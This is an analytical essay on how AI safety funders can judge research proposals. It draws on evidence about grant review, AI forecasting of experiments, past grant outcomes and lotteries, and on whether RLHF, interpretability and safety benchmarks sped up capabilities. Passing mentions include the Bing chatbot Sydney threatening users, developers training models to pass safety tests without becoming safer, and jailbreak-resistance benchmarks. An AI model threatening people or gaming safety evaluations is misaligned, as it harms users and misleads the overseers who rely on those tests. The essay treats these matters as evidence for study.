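Two analyses of nearly the same NIH data reached opposite conclusions about whether review scores predict results. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents. They compared applicants with similar records in the same field and year, so reviewers weren't just rewarding famous scientists.

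Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20% of applications. Within this group, the reviewers' score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than a randomly chosen grant from the less-cited half 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

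The results differ partly because the studies covered different ranges of scores. Li and Agha included grants that scored worse than the 40th percentile, which the NIH would hardly ever fund today. Fang and colleagues studied the range in which the NIH now makes its funding decisions.

They also asked different questions. Li and Agha estimated average differences, while Fang and colleagues examined how well a score predicts a single grant's outcome. Even in the narrower sample, each percentile point was associated with 9.6 more citations on average, so a ten-point advantage corresponded to 96 more. But a typical grant differed from its predicted total by about 600 citations. The benefit of choosing by score would therefore be noticeable to an agency with thousands of grants but not to a foundation with twenty, and most AI safety funders are closer to the foundation's position.

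Fang and colleagues also suspected that some of the remaining correlation was spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha largely avoid this problem by comparing grants within the same year.

### Screening out and ranking

People often conclude that review can weed out weak proposals but can't rank the strong ones. The second claim is well supported, except for the very best proposals. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top 2% earned significantly more citations than the rest, and Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the very best applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that ranking is weakest between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where agencies usually draw the funding line.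 It also raises the possibility that eminent scientists attract both high scores and citations.

There is less evidence for the first half than one might expect. Both analyses covered only funded grants, so they can't be used to tell what the rejected applicants would have achieved. Li and Agha found no evidence that, after controlling for applicants' records, scores helped identify which funded grants would lead to rarely cited work.

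The most direct support comes from *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. However, some of this gap may be arithmetic. If two reviewers each chose a fifth of the applications at random, they would agree, on average, on one in nine of the applications that at least one of them chose and two-thirds of those that at least one of them rejected. Reviewers with no judgement would therefore seem much better at recognising bad work than good work.

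Funders can still reasonably reject a proposal with a serious flaw, such as an experiment that can't answer the question it was designed for. Fang and colleagues say there is general agreement that reviewers can spot these flaws. But a funder who rejects 80% of proposals as "weak" relies on an ability that nobody has tested much.

### Novel proposals

Some reviewer errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier version of the work, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile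 points. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty.

A penalty of this size would rarely stop an outstanding proposal from being funded, but it could decide many cases near the funding line. The experiment recorded the proposals' scores but not the results of the research, so it doesn't prove that the novel proposals deserved better. The penalty is more worrying in AI safety than in an older field, because nobody knows yet which of the established approaches work.

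Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Weinberg worried about the opposite bias, that oceanographers would recommend more oceanography. Both biases can exist if specialists want more money for their field but see more faults in each proposal within it. A funder who sends interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers and theory proposals to generalists may favour theory by accident.

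### Funding people

If proposals are hard to judge, a funder could choose good researchers and let them decide what to work on. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that gives scientists long, flexible support and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

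Azoulay and colleagues could not assign scientists to the two systems at random. According to Slate, they instead compared how output changed over time for scientists appointed by HHMI in 1993–95 and for winners of prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to the award winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

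According to the blog Nintil, the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true. HHMI's selectors may have recognised people who were about to do their best work, and adjusting for past papers would not correct for that. The scientists also received both prestige and flexibility, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure. Nintil also notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself was unsure whether the model could scale.

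Within AI safety, the result is most relevant to slow work such as agent foundations, where a deliverable due in two years may push researchers towards a smaller question. But the field is young, so few of its researchers have the kind of record that HHMI could examine.

### What citations leave out

Nearly all of this evidence measures success by papers and citations. A citation is a sign that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning. An evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous release may receive no citations, and neither may a security measure that someone installs without publishing. A paper that makes models more capable could receive thousands. Patents, Li and Agha's other measure, are evidence of commercial value, which in safety work is a side benefit and sometimes a warning sign.

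Citations also follow fashion. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trained a program to predict papers' five-year citations from only their title, abstract and publication date. For papers from 2021, the rank correlation between its predictions and the real counts was 0.62. The program was not given the methods, data or proofs, though it had more information than a proposal would contain, because abstracts usually mention results. Judged by citations, the work on sparse autoencoders would probably look like a great success, although its results disappointed Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

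So the NIH studies are better evidence about the limits of reviewers than about what a safety funder should look for. If experts struggle to predict citations, which arrive within a few years and are easy to count, they are unlikely to find it easier to predict whether research will reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Predicting the results of AI research

Experiments can often show which of two AI research ideas works better, so researchers can test forecasts without waiting for citations. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

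Twenty-five experts in language AI judged 45 pairs, on topics that included alignment. Five experts with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The language model GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a search tool for older papers, got 64.4% on the same 45 and 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Models without that training did no better than guessing.

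The experts' result is less damning than it looks. They judged 22 pairs correctly and the trained model judged 29, but the sample is so small that the experts' true accuracy could be 60%. They also spent only nine minutes on each judgement, whereas a grantmaker can interview the applicant. Still, the result should worry a funder who relies on a quick impression, especially given the smaller finding that the experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

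The model's 77% accuracy was on published ideas. When Wen and colleagues tested it on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, it got 21 right (63.6%), which could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the approach with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past results reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Experience with many earlier outcomes seems to matter more than general ability. Safety grantmakers have little such experience, because most never find out whether a grant reduced risk.

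Newer models predict results better even without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and test 288 changes to programs for eight standard machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real outcomes (R² = 0.49).

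Bansal and colleagues use a formula to estimate how much a forecaster helps in choosing between ideas. If outcomes follow a bell curve, choosing the forecaster's top-ranked idea gives, on average, a fraction of the gain from choosing the best one, and that fraction equals the square root of R². It is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 9% for the NIH scores in the top 20%. The second figure is very rough because citations don't follow a bell curve, but the gap between the two kinds of foresight is still large.

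The tasks made forecasting easier than it would be in practice, though. Half of the ideas came from prompting for changes that would make the score worse, whereas researchers choose among ideas that are all supposed to help. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated changes that turned out to be large, but any uncertain forecaster will underestimate some of those. A funder sees only the forecast, so it is more useful to know how large the real change tends to be for a given prediction. By the reported figures, when Claude Opus 5.5, the best forecaster, predicted an improvement, the real one was about 80% as large on average, so its forecasts of improvement were slightly too optimistic.

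None of these studies is about whether an entire approach will succeed. The closest is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which compared people with GPT-4o on 100 scientific events. Given the same evidence, people were better at predicting whether, how and when an advance would happen. But GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Neither benchmark results nor citations can show whether a safety method will keep working on a more capable model.

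### Ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied a task closer to what a funder does. They had 43 researchers carry out 43 research ideas that experts had already scored. People had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written 24. Each project took about 100 hours, and six were about safety. New reviewers then scored the finished work from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

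| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI system's ideas looked better as written proposals but lost their advantage once somebody tried them. A funder who receives many AI-written proposals should expect the same, at least when the ideas come from models of the same generation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the system used.

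For the human ideas, the average effectiveness score hardly changed, so the first reviewers had been right about the group. But the correlation between the first and second scores was 0.02, so the first reviewers had almost no idea which projects would turn out to be effective. With only 19 ideas, the study could have missed a modest correlation, and using different reviewers the second time added some noise. Even so, the pattern is the same as in the NIH data, where scores are much more useful for a large group of grants than for any one of them.

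### How earlier safety grants turned out

Funders could learn a lot by reviewing their old grants, but few such reviews have been published. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of them. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small, often speculative grants to reduce catastrophic risks, many of them in AI safety. Nuño Sempere searched online for the outcomes of 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund awarded them.

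He judged six grants more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. He described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, although by his own count 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Either rate could be fine for a fund that takes risks, if the successes were large enough.

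Sempere acknowledged the limits of his evaluation. He worked alone, searched briefly and left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest. When he followed up on some of the projects for which he had found no output, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He published only two of his assessments, partly because a mistaken negative one could hurt somebody's career. One of the two published assessments was of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos' average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't say whether any of the viewers had become researchers or donors.

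The study can't show whether the fund chose well, because it didn't include the applicants the fund rejected. In a better study, grantmakers would record, before awarding any money, how likely they think each project is to reach a stated result. Later, they would check whether the funded and rejected projects reached those results. They could also check whether respondents to O'Brien's survey correctly predicted which areas would make measurable progress within two years.

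Sempere did notice that people with experience of what they proposed to do had done significantly better, which fits the case for funding people. He acknowledged that selecting for experience favours applicants who can afford to work for free until they have something to show. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, judges an idea separately from the person who would lead it. It accepts project ideas from people who don't expect to run them, and helps to find a leader for the projects it selects.

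### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, funders could choose among them without a ranking. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH identify the best 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* argues for such a "modified lottery", and New Zealand's Health Research Council was using one for its Explorer Grants by 2016.

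A lottery has a downside if the scores contain any information. Suppose the NIH could afford half of the applications in the top 20%. Picking the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five percentile points, or 48 citations per grant at the rate Fang and colleagues found. The average grant in Li and Agha's larger sample earned 291, so a lottery might give up about a sixth of the citations. The true loss is probably smaller, since part of the correlation may be spurious, but not negligible.

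In return, reviewers would save the time they spend on close decisions and would no longer penalize novel proposals that passed the first stage. In AI safety, where grantmakers are scarce, the time saved could be worth more than the lost accuracy. A lottery would also give funders unusually good evidence of what their money achieved, because only luck would separate the winners from the losers and a funder could compare the two groups a few years later.

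These are arguments for lotteries, but neither Fang and colleagues nor *Research Funding* tested a lottery against an ordinary panel. An AI safety funder would have to remove potentially harmful proposals before the draw. Funding the few outstanding proposals directly would also make sense, because scores are most informative for the top 2%.

### Staged grants

A funder can also buy information by staging its grants. Many projects receive a little money at first, and only those that meet a condition agreed in advance receive the rest.

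For example, suppose that ten projects cost $1 million each, two of them would succeed, and nobody can tell which. A funder with $3 million who picks three at random can expect 0.6 successes. Another funder with the same budget first gives each project $100,000, which leaves $2 million, enough to finish two projects at $900,000 each. If the early results are perfectly informative, both will succeed. If they are uninformative, the funder can expect only 0.4 successes and has wasted most of the first million. The two plans are equal when the early results raise the chosen projects' chance of success from 20% to 30%, so the results need to be only modestly informative for the second plan to do better.

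The first stage is also getting cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did the programming. The eight tasks were typical of AI research and included making models resist malicious prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing time on average (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth of what the experts cost on average.

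The model and the experts could use each result to choose the next experiment, so they didn't have to know in advance what would work. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. Where feedback is slow or ambiguous, a funder learns much less from a first stage, as DeepMind's team discovered during its first six months with sparse autoencoders. In agent foundations, six months of work might not produce anything that a funder could recognise as success or failure.

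Staged grants can also bring back the short cycles and unforgiving renewals that Azoulay and colleagues associated with less adventurous research. A funder can avoid some of this by applying the stopping rule to the project but not the researcher's salary. Someone whose idea fails after six months could then admit it and try another, instead of defending the first to keep their job.

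## Has safety research sped up more dangerous AI?

If nobody can reliably predict which safety research will succeed, funders can at least check whether earlier work did damage. Critics most often blame RLHF, interpretability and evaluations for making AI more capable or bringing powerful AI sooner. Assessing the damage means comparing what happened, which is often on record, with what would have happened without the safety researchers, which can only be estimated.

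### RLHF before ChatGPT

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought training on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to align an AI. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell which actions are good, and he wanted to work on the fixes. But most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in problems that would come up only if it worked. He built the basic version partly to change their minds. It was first used on simulated robots and Atari games.

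OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in a larger set, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 31,000 prompts, using the second model's predictions as the reward, and called the result InstructGPT.

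Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training for the larger InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

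That is strong evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but weaker evidence that it made them more capable, because InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in reduced these losses but did not remove them all. GPT-3 could probably already do much of what the contractors liked, and RLHF made those abilities easier to use. So if RLHF sped up dangerous AI, it probably did so mainly by making money and attracting competitors.

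### How much of ChatGPT was due to RLHF?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that at least half of that effect was due to RLHF.

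Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered much more. He argued that people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have surprised them about as much.

InstructGPT offers some evidence on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time over a baseline trained only to imitate contractors' answers. That is a clear advantage, but a preference rate doesn't measure how large the difference was or whether it would have mattered to someone trying a chatbot for the first time.

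Several commenters instead compared two of OpenAI's later models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and used reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. One regular user found the step from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 much bigger than the step from there to text-davinci-003, which seems to support Christiano. But because text-davinci-002 already depended on human feedback, the comparison shows how much reinforcement learning adds once a company is collecting that feedback, and very little about a world in which nobody had developed training on human feedback. OpenAI had also built both later models on a better base model than GPT-3, which accounts for some of the first step.

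Habryka then pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened users. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he judged the result commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. One commenter suggested that imitation and RLHF produce similarly good answers but that RLHF is better at preventing terrible ones. If so, both men could be partly right, because RLHF might have added little to what impressed users but made a large company much more willing to release the product.

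### A few days or a few months

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano had found the $10 billion implausible because, if every product and decision got that much credit, the total would far exceed the money invested. He accepted it when he learned how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. He also noted that his objection was flawed because the variances of independent causes add up, but their effects do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

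They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. If RLHF deserves half the credit, as Habryka believed, then by his estimate it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks.

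In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But all the numbers in the exchange are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and nobody derived them from data. They are most useful for showing how far apart the two men were. A funder who thinks a month matters little can reach the same decision about RLHF whichever of them they agree with.

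### Would someone else have done it?

One commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or made him responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma, but it means that if he counts the early arrival of RLHF as a benefit to safety, he must also count it as a harm.

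He thought the benefits were larger. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same machinery as RLHF. Researchers can also learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and people rarely care about a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has tried. He expected that if companies didn't have RLHF to hide problems, they would cover them up with cruder methods rather than fix them properly.

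In his own account, he gave a good argument against his work having had much impact, the one he found most compelling. The follow-up research mostly didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start producing interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. So safety researchers could have worked on something else for a few years and waited for companies to develop RLHF.

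It is hard to establish whether companies would have done so, because the people involved knew one another. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. According to Habryka, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

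Constitutional AI later replaced many of the human judgements in RLHF with an AI's. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Christiano said in 2023 that RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, but this newer training clearly does. It doesn't depend on human feedback, but labs may have found it easier to develop because they had already learned from RLHF how to apply reinforcement learning to large language models, though nobody knows how much easier.

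### Safety researchers and the scaling of language models

Christiano thought the case against safety researchers' work on training language models was stronger than the case against RLHF. Anthropic says that in 2019 several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data. It says they then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of these results.

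Some of this was safety work. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's co-founders, Dario Amodei said the team had made models larger because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder recalled that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. The forecasts were also useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model.

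The counterfactual is uncertain here too. Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. OpenAI's Alec Radford introduced first training transformers to predict text, also for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Anthropic, the computation used to train the largest models was already growing tenfold each year in the mid-2010s. Somebody would surely have trained a model like GPT-3 eventually, but even a six-month delay would be far longer than any discussed in the argument about RLHF. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution to this work.

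### Interpretability and faster architectures

The best-documented case against interpretability begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. The paper presented preliminary evidence that these heads produce most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Its researchers said they studied models this way partly to address safety problems.

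Other researchers used the finding to look for a replacement for attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each word to every other word. Attention needs a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a mechanism that needs less. The researchers chose among possible designs by testing them on small tasks drawn partly from interpretability research. In one task, a model sees a list of paired symbols, then one symbol again, and must recall its partner. Designs that did well on such tasks also did well at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers could use the tasks to reject bad designs with little computation.

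The resulting model, with 355 million parameters, predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size and took about a fifth less computation to train. Its mechanism was about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the language models that Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the smallest took almost as much computation to train as a transformer of its size.

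*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) reports that two recent capabilities papers cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and that the researchers who wrote them confirmed this. These are the researchers, mentioned earlier, who said they couldn't have done the work without interpretability. So interpretability influenced capabilities research, but their acknowledgement doesn't show how long the work would have taken otherwise. Poli and colleagues were also building on several years of research into alternatives to attention.

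*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about this episode, concluded that the new design probably wouldn't bring powerful AI much closer. A commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that none, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to the best models. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that interpretability had caused very few capability gains by 2023, and that most progress had come from high-level insight and trial and error. They suggested this might be because interpretability was not yet good enough to help anybody. If so, its lack of harm so far is weak evidence that it will remain harmless if it succeeds.

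In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Lucius Bushnaq thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any automated training. He thought people who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that a breakthrough in understanding superposition, for example, could make models far easier to read but might also cut the computation they need by a factor of ten. They expected a few large discoveries to do most of the good and most of the harm, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that a major breakthrough would be harmless too.

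One commenter on the case study argued that the field was already doing more harm than good. In their view, capabilities research will make more use of any given insight because it is easier than alignment research and employs more people. They also thought that interpretability had led to more and better papers on capabilities than on alignment.

Another commenter questioned whether "easier" implies "will benefit more". If there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more may add almost nothing, but a single workable method could be extremely valuable in a field that has none. The reply makes a fair point, but it assumes that interpretability will produce such a method.

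Nanda said in Hobbhahn and Chan's post that interpretability had so far done little for either safety or capabilities. He thought the choice of research project mattered more than whether to publish, since a project that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

### Evaluations as training targets

A safety test can do harm in two ways once developers try to score well on it. If the test mostly measures general ability, they will make their models more capable. If it measures something specific to safety, they may teach the model to pass without making it safer. Hobbhahn and Chan feared this would happen with tests of deception and, like Critch and Krueger, advised keeping some tests in reserve.

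GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is a good example of the first. Its creators built it for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Companies now routinely report GPQA scores to advertise how well their models reason about science. A company that competes on a score has a reason to choose training methods that raise it, even if it never trains on the questions themselves. GPQA probably had little effect on the pace of AI, since companies would otherwise have competed on some other hard test.

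By 2026 researchers were openly using safety benchmarks as targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on known alignment failures, and the agents searched for training methods that raised benchmark scores. This is how benchmarks are supposed to help, provided the improvement carries over to situations the benchmark doesn't cover. Tests of research ability are riskier, because an AI that gets better at safety research will probably get better at capabilities research too.

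### Measuring what safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks track their general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, a narrower meaning than Guest and colleagues'.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This one combination captured about 71% of the variation in the table. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, model i's capabilities score is

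capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The scores ran from −7.56 for a tiny model to 4.85 for one of the largest. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, on which a higher result always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
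|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
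| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. Hendrycks, the paper's senior researcher, had helped create ETHICS, one of the benchmarks the paper criticized.

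Small choices in how to measure calibration can greatly change how strongly it correlates with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and this term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

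Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that measured nothing would also have a low correlation. The correlations are also imprecise, because they are based on only 26 models. A rough 95% confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's 33% runs from about −10% to 65%, so it could belong in either group.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out safety methods improving a score by themselves. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, although it was no larger and did worse on several capabilities tests. The correlation describes how models differ, while a funder wants to know what a particular method does to one model. Ren and colleagues went beyond their evidence in concluding that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, because they tested benchmarks, not the theory's predictions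 about more advanced AI.

A direct test would be to train a model with the safety method and measure both effects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites researchers to do this for computer security by training a model in defensive skills and measuring how much it improves at defence and at attack. The company, which releases models that anyone can modify, also wants to know whether an attacker could remove any gap between the two gains.

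### Whether faster AI is itself the harm

The record supports some of the accusations. RLHF made language models much more useful, interpretability helped researchers design an alternative to attention that needs less compute, and developers have presented results that measure general ability as safety results. For example, Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting performance on a set of questions as a safety result when the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of any of this. The scaling work could have had the largest effect so far, and a future breakthrough in interpretability could have a larger one.

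Knowing exactly how many weeks safety research sped up AI wouldn't settle whether it did harm. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, then invest more suddenly once they realized their mistake. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because there would be less room to scale them up quickly afterwards. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thought extra time would be worth more then than earlier.

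One commenter objected that it would be even better if everyone agreed not to rush ahead, and that more advanced AI would help reckless developers as well as careful ones. Habryka worried less about powerful AI arriving weeks sooner than about Microsoft and Google joining the race, which he thought would make regulation harder. In his view, ChatGPT could have done serious harm even if it hadn't sped up the arrival of powerful AI at all.

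## Which institutions should do which research?

A funder who has picked an approach still has to decide who should carry it out. Christiano developed RLHF at a company that could apply it to its largest language model and sell the result. If he had worked at a university, the idea would probably have spread more slowly and done less of both the good and the harm that people now attribute to it.

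Institutional fit has six main parts. Access covers the models and computing power that researchers can use, and whether they can look inside a model or only talk to it. Skills are what the staff can do. Incentives are what the institution rewards, such as papers or products. Independence is the freedom to publish a result that the institution's owners or funders would dislike. The time horizon is how long people can work before they have to show something. The last part is the ability to get developers to use the results. Roughly, the main kinds of institution compare like this:

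| Institution | Access | Skills | Incentives | Independence | Time horizon | Getting results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Full | Engineering on very large models | Products, reputation, complying with the law | Low | Often 6 to 18 months | Direct |
| University | Mostly public models, limited computing power | Very broad, including pure mathematics | Publishable papers | High, unless companies pay | Years for tenured staff | Slow |
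| Nonprofit | Whatever labs permit or sell | Specialised | The mission, and pleasing funders | High towards labs, lower towards funders | The length of a grant | By persuading labs and officials |
| Government institute | Some access to labs' models, plus classified information | Security and evaluation | Public safety, avoiding blame | High, but needs labs' cooperation | Until budgets or ministers change | Through rules and official advice |
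| Purpose-built organisation | Depends on its security | Chosen for the approach | Set by founders and first funder | Depends on who pays | The length of the first grant | Unproven |

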